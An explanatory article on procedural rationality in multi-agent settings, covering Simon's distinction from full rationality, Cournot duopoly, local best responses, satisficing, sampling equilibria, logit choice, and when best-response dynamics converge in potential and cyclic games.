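# Procedural rationality as a standard for agents that choose with local information

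## What is procedural rationality, and what would it ask of an agent among other agents?

A choice is procedurally rational if it results from deliberation that is appropriate given the chooser's limits. It is fully rational only if it best serves the chooser's goals in the actual situation. A doctor who orders the right tests, reads them correctly and still picks a treatment that fails has met only the procedural standard. The idea developed between economics and psychology, and computer scientists have adopted it for systems in which many agents (people, firms, aircraft, programs) each decide for themselves. In these systems, it usually becomes a rule that each agent makes the choice that looks best at each step, given the information it has.

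The distinction comes from the economist and cognitive psychologist Herbert Simon. His 1976 essay *From substantive to procedural rationality* observed that economists and psychologists used the word "rational" for two different things. Economists called behaviour rational when it was "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" under the constraints of the situation, while psychologists called it rational when it was "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Simon called the economists' notion substantive rationality, or more plainly, full rationality. Once the chooser's goals are fixed, the environment determines which behaviour is rational in this sense, so an economist can predict behaviour without knowing how people think.

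Simon illustrated this with the cheapest adequate diet. A planner knows the price and composition of every food on sale. An adequate diet contains at least minimum amounts of certain proteins, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories between two bounds. If x_j is the quantity of food j and p_j its price, the task is to minimize the sum of p_j x_j subject to these requirements. Standard methods, such as the simplex algorithm, solve problems of this type exactly. Ties aside, only one diet is right, no matter how carefully somebody arrived at another. A student of procedure would instead ask how much computing time the simplex algorithm takes compared with a rival method.

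The gap between the two standards starts to matter in the travelling salesman problem, where the salesman wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Checking every order of the cities would find it, but twenty cities already allow about 60 quadrillion round trips. Mathematicians have since solved particular cases with tens of thousands of cities, yet nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Simon's point therefore still holds: there is no use in telling someone to take the best route if no practical procedure finds it. A theory of rationality for this problem has to compare procedures by how good a route they find and how much work they take, and the aim becomes finding a good route rather than the best one.

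The standard depends heavily on the word "appropriate", for which Simon gave no general test. In computing, procedures can be judged mostly by their efficiency, but people are harder to assess. In one kind of experiment that Simon described, subjects watch a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are O, and earn a reward for each correct prediction. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does it. Subjects look for a pattern, guess X about as often as it appears, and are right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). This falls short of full rationality, but whether it is also a procedural failure depends on what they had reason to believe. Looking for a pattern is a sensible way to begin if they do not know that the sequence is random, but it stops being sensible after several hundred fruitless trials.

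Simon is better known for the phrase "bounded rationality", which he published in 1957. Barros, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, argues that bounded rationality is essentially a negative idea, because it means that people cannot be fully rational but leaves open what they do instead. Procedural rationality specifies what they do, in procedures definite enough to write as a computer program. Barros suspects that the older phrase spread partly because it was vague enough for any critic of full rationality to adopt. Simon did not keep the two terms apart consistently, but the distinction is useful because it lets us call an agent procedurally rational when we approve of how it copes with the limits that bounded rationality describes.

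### When the best choice depends on other people's choices

Unlike diets and routes, rival firms react to each other's choices. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838, in French), Cournot imagined two people who own identical springs and sell the water in the same market, with no production costs. The price falls as their combined sales rise, so each owner's income depends on how much both sell. Suppose, for illustration, that the price is 12 minus total sales. If the rival sells q, a seller who sells x earns x(12 − q − x), which is largest when x = (12 − q)/2. A seller alone in the market would sell 6. If a second seller then enters, its best reply is 3. The first seller then does best with 4.5, the second with 3.75, and so on, with the adjustments shrinking as both sellers approach 4.

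A seller cannot work out which output maximises its profit without some view of what its rival will do, and the rival is in the same position. Simon called this problem the "permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory". Cournot avoided it by assuming a procedure in which each seller observes the other's output, treats it as fixed, and calculates its own. Economists later proposed other solutions, such as having one firm lead and the rest follow. Simon objected that all these solutions rest on some assumption about how firms decide, which a theory of full rationality was supposed to do without. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon 1996) took the argument further. Cournot's firms think only one move deep, but a firm that allows for its rival's reaction should also allow for the reaction to its own reaction, and there is no natural place to stop. Simon concluded that rationality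 is "effectively undefinable" among competitors with unlimited powers of outguessing.

Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, supplies the standard vocabulary. A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each agent's choice is a best response to the others'. In symbols, write u_i(a_i, a_−i) for the payoff of agent i when it takes action a_i and the others take a_−i. The combination a* is a Nash equilibrium if u_i(a_i*, a_−i*) ≥ u_i(a_i, a_−i*) for every agent i and every action a_i open to that agent. Let each spring owner choose between selling 3 and selling 4, with the first seller's income written first:

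| | Second seller sells 3 | Second seller sells 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First seller sells 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| First seller sells 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

Selling 4 is the best response to a rival who sells 3 (it earns 20 rather than 18) and also to a rival who sells 4 (16 rather than 15). The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where both sell 4. Both sellers would earn more in the top left cell, but either could gain by switching to 4, and Cournot saw that only "a formal engagement" could keep them there.

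The table has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, selling 4 pays more whatever the rival does, so a fully rational seller doesn't need to guess, and Simon's claim that the game has no obvious rational strategy is too strong. His argument has more force in games where no action is best against every choice the other player might make. Pradelski and Tarbush (2024), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, discuss one that Arad and Rubinstein devised. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The best response to 20 is 19, to 19 it is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best response is 20 again. No pair of requests is therefore a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium exists only if the players choose at random with the right probabilities, and a player facing such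 an opponent has no reason to prefer one request in the mix to another. Full rationality is thus well defined when one action is best whatever the others do or when their choices are known, but in other cases it requires a theory of how they choose.

### Three ways for a best response to be local

The textbook best response requires an agent to know the relevant payoffs and what everyone else is doing. Agents in large systems know less, and what they compute is usually called a *local* best response. "Local" can refer to three separate limits. An agent may see only part of the system, look only one step ahead, or treat its own choice as the only thing that can change.

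Markets are a familiar example of agents choosing with partial information. As Simon pointed out, buyers and sellers of brussels sprouts need to know little beyond the prices and qualities of what they buy and the costs of what they produce. In simulated markets, traders who knew only the lowest price at which they should sell, or the highest at which they should buy, approached equilibrium almost as fast as rational traders. Agents can also have a limited view of their own options. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) models agents that each adjust only the variables assigned to them, using information from their neighbours in a network. The most constrained agents can search only 0.1% of a variable's range in either direction per step.

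A short horizon is a different handicap. A spring owner who raises output from 3 to 4 while the rival stays at 3 earns 20 until the rival follows, and 16 after that. Cournot called the benefit temporary and expected the seller to be "punished for his mistake".

Some designers build a short horizon into the mechanism itself. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction through which self-interested agents, such as aircraft converging on one waypoint, agree on a single shared plan. At each turn, an agent names the option with the highest stepwise payoff, which is what it would get if the process stopped at that step with that option chosen. In the paper's two-agent example, an agent that names an option promises the other agent one unit of a tradable asset if that option wins. Option 1 costs the first agent 10 and the second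 agent 7; option 2 costs them 4 and 9. The first agent names option 2. A unit is worth 1.2 to the second agent, so it compares −7 for option 1 with −7.8 for option 2, and names option 1. The first agent names option 2 again, which adds a second unit to its promise. The second agent now compares −8.2 for option 1 with −6.6 for option 2, and agrees to option 2.

The second agent conceded too early. If it had refused once more, the first agent would still have preferred option 2 and named it a third time, and the second agent could then have had one more unit when it conceded. Im and colleagues do not include such forward-looking strategies in their model.

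The remaining limit is that the agent doesn't account for how others will reply to its choice. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) contrasts best response rationality with first mover rationality, where an agent picks the action that is best once the others have best-responded to it. At the springs, a seller who reasons this way sells 6. The rival's best response is 3, the price is 3, and the first mover earns 18, compared with 16 at the Nash equilibrium. Cournot's sellers never discover this because each treats the other's output as fixed, and selling 6 against a rival fixed at 4 would earn only 12.

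An agent can have one of these limits without the others. Cournot's sellers have a complete view of their market, since they know the demand curve and each other's output. Their best responses are local only because they don't look ahead or expect their rivals to react.

### Optimising a small problem, or stopping at good enough

Simon proposed a different way to choose with limited knowledge, which he called satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) describes a chooser who starts with an aspiration level, a view of how good an option ought to be, then searches until an option reaches it and takes that one. With experience, the aspiration level rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Simon (1978) gave his own career as an example in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*. He had never heard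 of molecular biology or high energy physics, and "simply picked the first profession that sounded fascinating".

An agent that chooses a local best response fully optimises, but over a small problem, rather than settling for an option that is good enough. The spring owner works out the single best output against the rival's present one. The agent in the auction takes the highest stepwise payoff even if the next best is only slightly lower.

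The contrast is real but not sharp, because in 1976 Simon counted two ways of handling intractable problems as satisficing. One is to accept a satisfactory option in a realistic model. The other is to compute the exact optimum of a simplified model, as Simon and his colleagues had done in a rule for setting a factory's production level each period. They treated all costs as quadratic, which made the best decision easy to compute and meant that the factory needed only a forecast of average sales, not the full distribution of possible sales. They did not think real costs were quadratic, but they thought the best decision in the model would be a good one in the factory. Simon added that anyone who uses such a rule must justify that belief case by case.

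A local best response is also the optimum of a simplified model. In Cournot's version, the model assumes that the other agents keep their choices fixed. An agent that uses this model also has to justify its simplification, which is hard in the springs example because the assumption is false at every step toward equilibrium and becomes true only once equilibrium is reached.

Pradelski and Tarbush count an agent as satisficed at level k if its action is among its k best replies to the others, so k = 1 is an ordinary best response. Suppose an agent has m options but only has time to examine m − k + 1 of them, and picks the best of those. At most k − 1 of the unexamined options can be better, so its choice is certain to be among its top k. An observer could describe the same behaviour as optimising over a part or as satisficing over the whole. Accepting lower-ranked replies also makes more outcomes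 stable. In the shekel game, both players asking for 20 is an equilibrium if each will accept a second-best reply. Pradelski and Tarbush report that about 63% of games have an equilibrium in which every agent plays a best response without randomising, whereas nearly all games have an equilibrium if a single agent may settle for its second-best reply, with exceptions that grow rapidly rarer as the number of agents rises. This standard depends only on rank, whereas Simon's satisficer has an aspiration level, and the second-best of ten bad options may fall far below it.

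### Judging an agent and designing a system

Procedural rationality can serve as a standard for judging an agent or as a specification for building a system, and writers who use the term do not always make clear which they intend. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses Simon's ideas as a standard. An agent behaves correctly, on this view, if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and what it can do, and part of its job is to decide how much time, money and computation to spend on deciding. Im and colleagues write a specification. For them procedural rationality is a feature of the moves that their auction prescribes, "conditional on participation", and an agent has it by picking the option with the highest stepwise payoff. (A narrower usage, found for instance in *A game played by tandem-running ants* (2025), reserves the term for choosers guided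 by their own past experience of what each action led to.)

An agent can satisfy the specification without meeting the standard. A program that gives way at the first opportunity in every round of the auction, even against an opponent that has learned to hold out, follows the rule, but few people would call its deliberation appropriate. Conversely, the opponent breaks the rule by holding out, but has good reasons to. Unlike a formula, Simon's word "appropriate" leaves room for such judgements. The advantage of a formula is that an engineer can check whether an agent satisfies it and a mathematician can prove things about it.

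Four tests help determine whether such a rule is desirable, in either role. One is whether the agent can carry it out. Cournot's seller needs to know the rival's output and the whole demand curve, but Simon doubted that real firms can do more than guess roughly how sales vary with price. An agent in the auction needs to know only its own costs, the value it places on the traded asset, and the public record of offers and payments.

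Another test is whether the process settles. The spring owners converge on 4 each, but if two players of the shekel game take turns best-responding, their choices cycle from 20 down to 11 and back indefinitely.

Whether the result is good for the group depends on which group is meant. Two sellers who reach the Nash equilibrium earn 16 each, less than the 18 each they would earn by agreement, but their customers pay 4 instead of 6.

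The final question is whether others can exploit the agent. Anyone who always best-responds is predictable. A rival who knows this can commit to selling 6 and reduce the other seller's income from 16 to 9, even though that seller never breaks the rule.

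## How does an agent choose when it can only try out its own actions?

Many agents know far less about their situation than Cournot's sellers do. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, imagine someone who has just moved to a town and has to find a route to work. She knows which roads exist and that other people use them, but not which ones get congested. She could try each route once and keep the quickest. But she may try the best road on the day of a baseball game and so reject it. Once she settles on a route, she also adds to the traffic that the next newcomer meets.

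In Osborne and Rubinstein's model, an agent tries every action once, links each action to the payoff it happened to bring, and from then on uses the action with the highest payoff. The agent forms no view of what others are doing and needs to know only which actions it can take. Osborne and Rubinstein argue that if the agent doesn't know how its payoffs depend on everyone's actions, trying out its own actions is the only sensible course.

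One trial is weak evidence. *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) gives an example in which one action pays $0 or $2 and another pays $1 or $3, each with equal chance. The second pays a dollar more on average. But a quarter of the time, when the agent tries each once, the first pays $2 and the second $1, and the agent keeps the worse action for good.

### A distribution that reproduces itself

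In a game, the odds of such an accident depend on what the other agents choose, and they have chosen in the same way. Suppose that members of a large population meet in random pairs. Each newcomer tries every action once, each time against a different, randomly drawn member, and keeps the winner. Write α(a) for the share of the population that uses action a, and w(a, α) for the probability that a does best in a newcomer's trials, with ties broken at random. The population is in an S(1) equilibrium if

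w(a, α) = α(a) for every action a.

In other words, newcomers choose each action in the same proportions as existing members do, so their arrival leaves those proportions unchanged. (The 1 refers to the single trial of each action.) Mathematicians call such a distribution a fixed point, and every game with finitely many actions has at least one. Osborne and Rubinstein also offer a less literal reading, in which the agent imagines the trials by drawing on experience of similar situations, and Rubinstein prefers this reading.

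Their first example has two actions. The table gives the agent's own payoff:

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 2 | 4 |
| Agent plays b | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the share of the population that plays a. If the agent tries a against an opponent who plays b, it gets 4, and a is sure to win. This happens with probability 1 − p. If it tries a against an opponent who plays a, it gets only 2, and a wins only if the trial of b brings 1. This happens with probability p(1 − p). In equilibrium, the two probabilities must add up to p:

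p = (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p².

The solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. The mixed Nash equilibrium instead requires both actions to have the same average payoff, so 2p + 4(1 − p) = 3p + (1 − p), which gives p = 0.75.

When 62% of the population play a, action a has an average payoff of 2.76 and b has 2.24, so the other 38% are using the worse action. They would gain by switching, but both of their trials were against opponents who played a, which made b look better. Even so, the population's average payoff is 2.56, slightly above the 2.5 at the Nash equilibrium.

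The rule also ignores how much better one payoff is than another. If the 4 in the table became 400, the Nash share of a would rise to 99.75%, but the sampling agents would still choose a 62% of the time, because only the order of the payoffs matters to them. They also credit their own action with payoff differences that the opponent's action caused. If everyone received 10 extra whenever their opponent played b, whichever action they took themselves, the bonus would be irrelevant to the choice between a and b, and the Nash share of a would stay at 75%. But a would then win a newcomer's trials only if the trial of a earned the bonus, so its share among sampling agents would fall from 62% to 50%.

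### Why agents give their books away

Mistaken credit can even lead agents to choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that pays less than some other action whatever the opponent does. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people own two books each. Each person values their own books at 1 apiece and the other's at 3. Both decide at the same time how many books to give away, with no promise of anything in return:

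| | Partner gives 0 | Partner gives 1 | Partner gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Give 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Give 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Giving nothing is best in every column, so the only Nash equilibrium is that nobody gives. That is also an S(1) equilibrium, but in another S(1) equilibrium about 52% give nothing, 28% give one book and 20% give both.

Agents give because they compare payoffs earned against partners who behaved differently. An agent who tries keeping both books with a partner who gives nothing gets 2. If it then tries giving both to a partner who also gives both, it gets 6 and concludes that giving is better. An agent with a single view of its partner, right or wrong, could never reach that conclusion, because it would compare its actions against the same partner behavior. Givers would do better by keeping their books. In this equilibrium, people who keep both average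 about 4.05, against 3.05 for those who give one and 2.05 for those who give both. But a book is worth more to the person who receives it than to the giver, so the average payoff is about 3.4, compared with 2 if nobody gives.

Trying out each action seems like appropriate deliberation for an agent that knows nothing about the game except its own list of actions. But someone who knows what their own books are worth to them should notice that giving one away lowers their payoff by 1 regardless of what comes back. Osborne and Rubinstein accept that a player who could see this connection but misses it is boundedly rational. They make a similar concession about the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop or to pass the move on. In the only Nash equilibrium, the first player stops at once, although both would do better if play continued. Sampling players almost never stop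 at once in a long enough game, but this result makes sense only for players who fail to understand the game's structure. The second player may reject stopping because of a trial in which the first player had already stopped, leaving the second player no decision to make.

An S(1) equilibrium need not survive a small disturbance. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, studied this by letting the population change as members leave and newcomers replace them. The share of each action then moves according to

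dα(a)/dt = w(a, α) − α(a),

so an action spreads when newcomers choose it more often than the existing members do. In the book exchange, the equilibrium without gifts turns out to be unstable and the one with gifts stable. Sethi simulated a population in which 98% gave nothing at the start, and it moved quickly to the equilibrium with gifts.

Suppose a tiny share ε of the population gives books away. When a newcomer tries keeping both books, the partner almost always gives nothing, so the newcomer gets 2. The newcomer then tries giving one book and, in a separate trial, giving two. If the partner in either of these trials is a giver, the newcomer gets at least 3 and becomes a giver too. This happens with probability about 2ε, so givers make up a larger share of newcomers than of the population, and giving spreads.

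For giving to spread when it is rare, a newcomer needs two chances to meet a giver, and one meeting has to be enough to mislead it. The book exchange provides two chances because it has two ways of giving. With three players, two actions are enough, because each trial involves two other people. Sethi's three-player Prisoner's Dilemma settles with about 72% defecting, although defection is strictly dominant. The same happens with contributions to a public good. Suppose each unit contributed costs the giver 1 and returns β, less than 1, to every member of a group of three or more. Contributing nothing is then dominant, but if β is above one half, a population in which nobody contributes is unstable.

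### Trying each action more than once

An agent can try to avoid such mistakes by gathering more evidence. In an S(K) equilibrium, each agent tries every action K times, against a new opponent each time, and chooses the one with the highest total payoff.

Suppose there is a large population of spring owners, matched in pairs, who can each sell either 3 or 4 and earn the same incomes as before. A seller that tries each output once finds 3 better only if its rival sells 3 when it tries 3, so that it earns 18, and sells 4 when it tries 4, so that it earns 16. If a share q of sellers choose 3, this happens with probability q(1 − q), which is less than q, so the share choosing 3 falls to zero. For the same reason, no strictly dominated action survives in an S(1) equilibrium when two players have two actions each.

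If a seller tries each output twice and meets one rival who sells 3 while trying 3 itself, its trials of 3 bring 18 + 15 = 33 and its trials of 4 bring 16 + 16 = 32, so it chooses 3. Either of its two trials of 3 can bring such a meeting, so selling 3 spreads when it is rare. The population settles with about 26% selling 3 and an average income of about 16.7, above the 16 of the Nash equilibrium. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) proves more generally that with two or three trials, between 24% and 33% of players cooperate, provided that cooperating against a defector doesn't lower a player's payoff too much. This condition becomes stricter as the number of trials rises. With four trials of each output, a seller who meets one such rival while trying 3 gets 63 from selling 3 and 64 from selling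 4, so a population in which nearly everyone sells 4 stays that way.

This makes it risky to draw conclusions from the S(1) case, which most of the literature studies because it is the easiest to analyse. The number of trials also matters in coordination games. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025) describes a game with two pure equilibria in which single trials lead to only one of them, while a second trial makes the other reachable for some payoffs.

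The outcome is simpler when K is very large. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that if S(K) equilibria approach some distribution as K grows without bound, that distribution is a Nash equilibrium. If it were not, some action in use would have a lower average payoff than another. By the law of large numbers, agents with enough trials would almost never see the worse action do better, so its share would shrink to zero, contradicting the assumption that it is in use. If a game has only one Nash equilibrium, agents who sample enough must therefore end up close to it.

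The converse is false, since sampling agents approach some Nash equilibria and not others. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while two risky actions each pay 0 against themselves, 2 against each other and 1 against the safe action. If everyone plays safe, nobody can gain by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But as K grows, the population approaches a state in which only a quarter play safe. In that state each risky action pays 1 on average, so it has roughly an even chance of beating the safe action in a newcomer's trials. The newcomer plays safe only if both risky actions fall short, which happens about a quarter of the time. Even at K = 1 sampling can rule out Nash equilibria, as it does when a buyer and a seller choose reservation prices.

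Nor does more evidence always make agents better off. Osborne and Rubinstein give this game:

| | Opponent plays top | Opponent plays bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays top | 0 | 2 |
| Agent plays bottom | 0 | 1 |

Top is never worse than bottom and sometimes better. Let p be the share who play top. A newcomer tries each action once. Top gives the higher payoff if its trial met an opponent who plays bottom. If both trials met opponents who play top, the payoffs tie and the newcomer picks top half the time. So p = (1 − p) + p²/2, and p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The average payoff in the population is 2p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 − p², or about 0.66. With two trials of each action, the share who play top rises to 0.64 and the average payoff falls to 0.59. As the number of trials of each action, K, grows further, nearly everyone learns that top is better, and the average payoff falls towards 0.

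The agents learn nothing false. At K = 1, those who play top earn 0.83 on average and those who play bottom earn 0.41, so any single agent would do better by sampling more carefully. But an agent who plays bottom benefits whoever meets it, and careful sampling removes such agents from the population. The same is true of the books and the springs, where an agent that gives away a book or sells only 3 is making a mistake and its partner profits.

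### Watching other people instead

An agent that knows the payoff table but not what others are doing can observe some of their actions instead of trying out its own. Osborne and Rubinstein (2003), in *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting*, model agents who observe the actions of a few other people, treat this sample as an exact picture of the population, and choose a best response to it. Economists call this rule action sampling and the earlier one payoff sampling.

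In the game with payoffs 2, 4, 3 and 1, an agent that observes one other person does the opposite of what it sees, so half the population plays each action. An agent that observes two people plays b only if both of them play a. The share of a, p, therefore satisfies p = 1 − p² again and is 0.62, the same as when agents try their own actions once. With three observations, the share is 0.68.

The two rules lead to different choices in the book exchange. An action sampler compares the payoffs of its actions under a single estimate of how the population behaves. Giving nothing is best under every such estimate, so it never gives a book away. It can still misjudge how other people will behave. In Osborne and Rubinstein's voting example, supporters of a left, a centre and a right candidate each ask two other people how they will vote. A left supporter votes for the centre only if one of the two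 intends to vote centre and the other right, because the race then seems to be a tie between those candidates. Right supporters reason the same way. If left and right have equal support, the centre candidate wins as long as just over a seventh of the voters prefer that candidate.

Which rule is appropriate depends on what an agent can observe. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, suggest payoff sampling for agents who can't see their opponents' actions or don't know the payoffs, and action sampling for those who know the payoffs but would find it costly to learn how the whole population behaves. (In laboratory games that they cite, both predicted people's choices better than Nash equilibrium did.)

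In their own example, sampling errors hurt the group. Buyers and sellers of houses can each be tough or soft, and if both are tough, the deal often falls through. When agents move towards whatever currently pays more, one side of the market ends up tough and the other soft, and every sale goes through. With small samples, either rule can instead lead to a stable state in which both sides are often tough and many deals fail. Under action sampling, this can happen even if only a small minority of agents rely on small samples and the rest know exactly how the other side behaves, as long as the gain from being tough with a soft opponent is fairly small or fairly large.

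### Choosing with noise

Economists more often explain mistakes by assuming that agents know the average payoffs but choose between them imperfectly. This is the idea of McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In its most common version, called logit choice, an agent chooses action i with probability

exp(u_i/η) / Σ_j exp(u_j/η),

where u_i is the average payoff of action i and η > 0 measures the noise. As η falls towards zero, the agent comes close to always choosing a best response. If η is very large, it chooses almost at random.

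Unlike payoff samplers, logit agents rarely make mistakes that would lose them a lot. In the game with payoffs 2, 4, 3 and 1, logit agents with η = 1 choose a about 62% of the time, the same share as agents who try each action once. But if the 4 becomes 400, the logit agents' share rises to about 99%, while the samplers' stays at 62%. In the book exchange, logit agents with η = 1 give away one book 24% of the time and both books 9% of the time, whatever anyone else does, because each book given away always lowers their payoff by 1. Samplers give books away only if some of the people they meet do.

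An agent can have poor information and also choose imperfectly. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) combines logit choice with action sampling. Each agent observes k others, calculates the payoff each action would give if the whole population behaved like the sample, and applies the logit formula to the results. The two kinds of error interact. Suppose η = 1 and an agent's estimate of an action's payoff is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The errors cancel on average, but the action's weight in the formula, exp(u), is multiplied by 2.72 in one case and 0.37 in the other, for an average of 1.54. Agents therefore choose actions whose estimated payoffs fluctuate more more often than the true payoffs warrant, which Osawa calls a variance premium.

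With two actions, large samples and payoffs that depend linearly on the population shares, the premium always favours the worse action. If an agent would choose the better action 90% of the time, an error in favour of that action can raise this rate by at most 10 percentage points, while an error against it can lower the rate by far more. Osawa leaves open what happens when agents who choose with noise try out their own actions instead of observing others.

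Small samples can also help a population leave a bad convention. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both use the better technology, 1 each if both use the worse one, and nothing if they differ. Nearly everyone uses the worse technology. An agent that observes two people and sees one user of the better technology estimates that half the population uses it, expects 1 from switching and 0.5 from staying, and will probably switch. An agent that observes four people and sees one such user expects 0.5 from switching and 0.75 from staying. Osawa proves that this game has only one equilibrium if agents observe three people or fewer, and that it approaches universal use of the better technology as the noise vanishes. If they observe more than three and there is little noise, a population that starts with the worse technology can keep using it.

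## When do local best responses settle down?

Spring owners who best-respond in turn settle on 4 each, whereas players of the shekel game cycle for ever. Graph colouring, a standard problem in computer science, helps to explain the difference. Each agent in a network picks a colour and wants as few neighbours as possible to share it. Radio stations choosing frequencies have the same problem, since neighbours on the same frequency interfere. An agent's local best response is the colour that the fewest neighbours use, which it can find by looking only at them.

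Suppose agents move one at a time, and each switches colour only when that reduces its own clashes. If an agent with three clashes switches to a colour that gives it one, it has two fewer clashes. So does the whole network, because the switch doesn't affect links between other agents. Every switch therefore lowers the total number of clashes by at least one, even though no agent needs to know that total. The total starts no higher than the number of links and can't fall below zero, so the agents stop after no more switches than there are links.

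However, agents may stop switching while avoidable clashes remain. Suppose six agents in a ring can each use red (R) or blue (B), and their colours in order are R R B R B B. The first two agents clash, and so do the last two. Each of these four agents has one red neighbour and one blue neighbour, so switching would only replace one clash with another. Nobody switches, although alternating colours would avoid all clashes. The first and last agents could remove both clashes by switching at the same moment. The clashes would also disappear if the first agent were willing to switch without gaining, because the last agent would then have two clashes and a reason to switch. But agents who switch without gaining may keep doing so, and the limit on the number of switches no longer holds.

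The limit also depends on agents taking turns. If two neighbours are both red and move simultaneously, both turn blue, then both turn red again, and they keep switching for ever. Each chooses the best response to the other's current colour, but the other changes colour at the same time. If they take turns, one switch solves the problem. They can also move simultaneously if they switch at random. If each clashing agent switches with probability one half, there is an even chance in each round that exactly one of them switches, so the pair needs two rounds on average.

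### Potential games

Monderer and Shapley, in *Potential Games* (1996), studied the general property behind the colouring argument. A game has a potential if there is a function P of everyone's actions such that, whenever a single agent i changes its action from a_i to b_i,

P(b_i, a_−i) − P(a_i, a_−i) = u_i(b_i, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i).

When an agent moves, P rises by exactly as much as that agent gains. In the colouring game, P is minus the number of clashes. If there are finitely many combinations of actions, P can't rise for ever, so agents who move one at a time, and only when they gain by it, must eventually stop. They stop at a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. The order of moves doesn't matter, and agents don't have to choose their best response as long as every move is an improvement. The argument also works if P rises by any amount whenever the mover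 gains.

The two springs also have a potential, P = 12(x + y) − x² − y² − xy, where x and y are the amounts the two sellers sell. When both sell 3, P is 45. If the first seller switches to 4, it gains 2 and P rises to 47. If the second seller follows, it gains 1 and P reaches its maximum of 48, but the sellers' joint income has fallen from 36 to 32. Each move changes the potential by the mover's private gain, so a rising potential does not mean that the group is doing better.

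Road traffic is another example. Suppose a road takes 10 minutes with one driver, 20 with two and 30 with three. When three drivers use it, its count is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, and the total is the sum of the counts for all roads. A driver who leaves the road lowers its count by 30, the time she was spending there. If she joins another road, she raises its count by the time she will spend on that one. The total therefore changes by the same amount as her travel time. Robert Rosenthal used this sum in 1973 to prove that every congestion game, in which agents choose among resources that get slower or costlier with use, has a pure Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) notes that Monderer and Shapley proved a converse, that every game with an exact potential is essentially a congestion game.

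### Going round in circles

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a coin from the second if they match and loses one if they don't. If both show heads, the second player switches to tails. The first then switches to tails, the second switches back to heads, and the first does the same, so both show heads again. Each switch turns a loss of one coin into a gain of one, so a potential would have to rise by 2 four times and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. The game's only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. Players who always pick a definite best response to the other's last move never reach it.

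Best responders can also fail to reach a pure equilibrium when one exists. Lucet, Surugue and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Iterated Round Robin*, study agents who divide up items by taking turns to pick. Each agent submits a ranking of the items and, on its turn, is assigned the highest-ranked item still available. Agents may revise their rankings after seeing the result, and the items are handed out only when the revisions stop.

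In one example, agent 1 values items b, d, a and c at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and agent 2 values d, c, b and a at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Agent 1 picks first. Both begin with honest rankings, and each row after the first follows from a best response by one agent:

| Agent 1's ranking | Agent 2's ranking | Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| b d a c | d c b a | b, a (worth 6) | d, c (worth 7) |
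| d b a c | d c b a | d, b (worth 7) | c, a (worth 4) |
| d b a c | b a c d | d, a (worth 5) | b, c (worth 5) |
| b d a c | b a c d | b, d (worth 7) | a, c (worth 4) |

Whether these agents settle depends on which of two best responses to the last row agent 2 chooses. If it returns to its honest ranking, the cycle starts again. If it submits b d a c, it also receives d and c, but agent 1 then has no profitable reply, so the process ends.

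A game is weakly acyclic if, from any starting point, at least one sequence of improving moves leads to a pure equilibrium, even if others cycle. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* shows that in these games a scheduler can guarantee an equilibrium by forbidding certain moves. Lucet and colleagues find such a restriction for round robin. An agent may swap two items in its ranking only if it moves down an item that it receives both before and after the swap. With two agents and m items, the swaps then stop after at most m(m − 1)/2 steps, or 6 for four items, because each swap reduces the number of pairs of items that the agents rank in opposite orders. With more agents, the process still stops, but the proven limit is m! − 1, or 23 for four items. At that point, no agent can gain by a permitted swap, though some agent might still gain by a forbidden one.

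### How long settling can take

A proof that agents will eventually stop switching may still allow them an impractical amount of time. Suppose some clashes in the colouring game are worse than others, so each link has a weight and each agent tries to minimise the total weight of its own clashes. Every switch still lowers the total weight of clashes across the network, but perhaps by only 1 when the total is a billion. A billion takes only 30 binary digits to write down, and each extra digit doubles the number of switches this argument allows.

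Fabrikant and colleagues proved that some congestion games have starting points from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long, so no choice of who moves next can avoid the delay.

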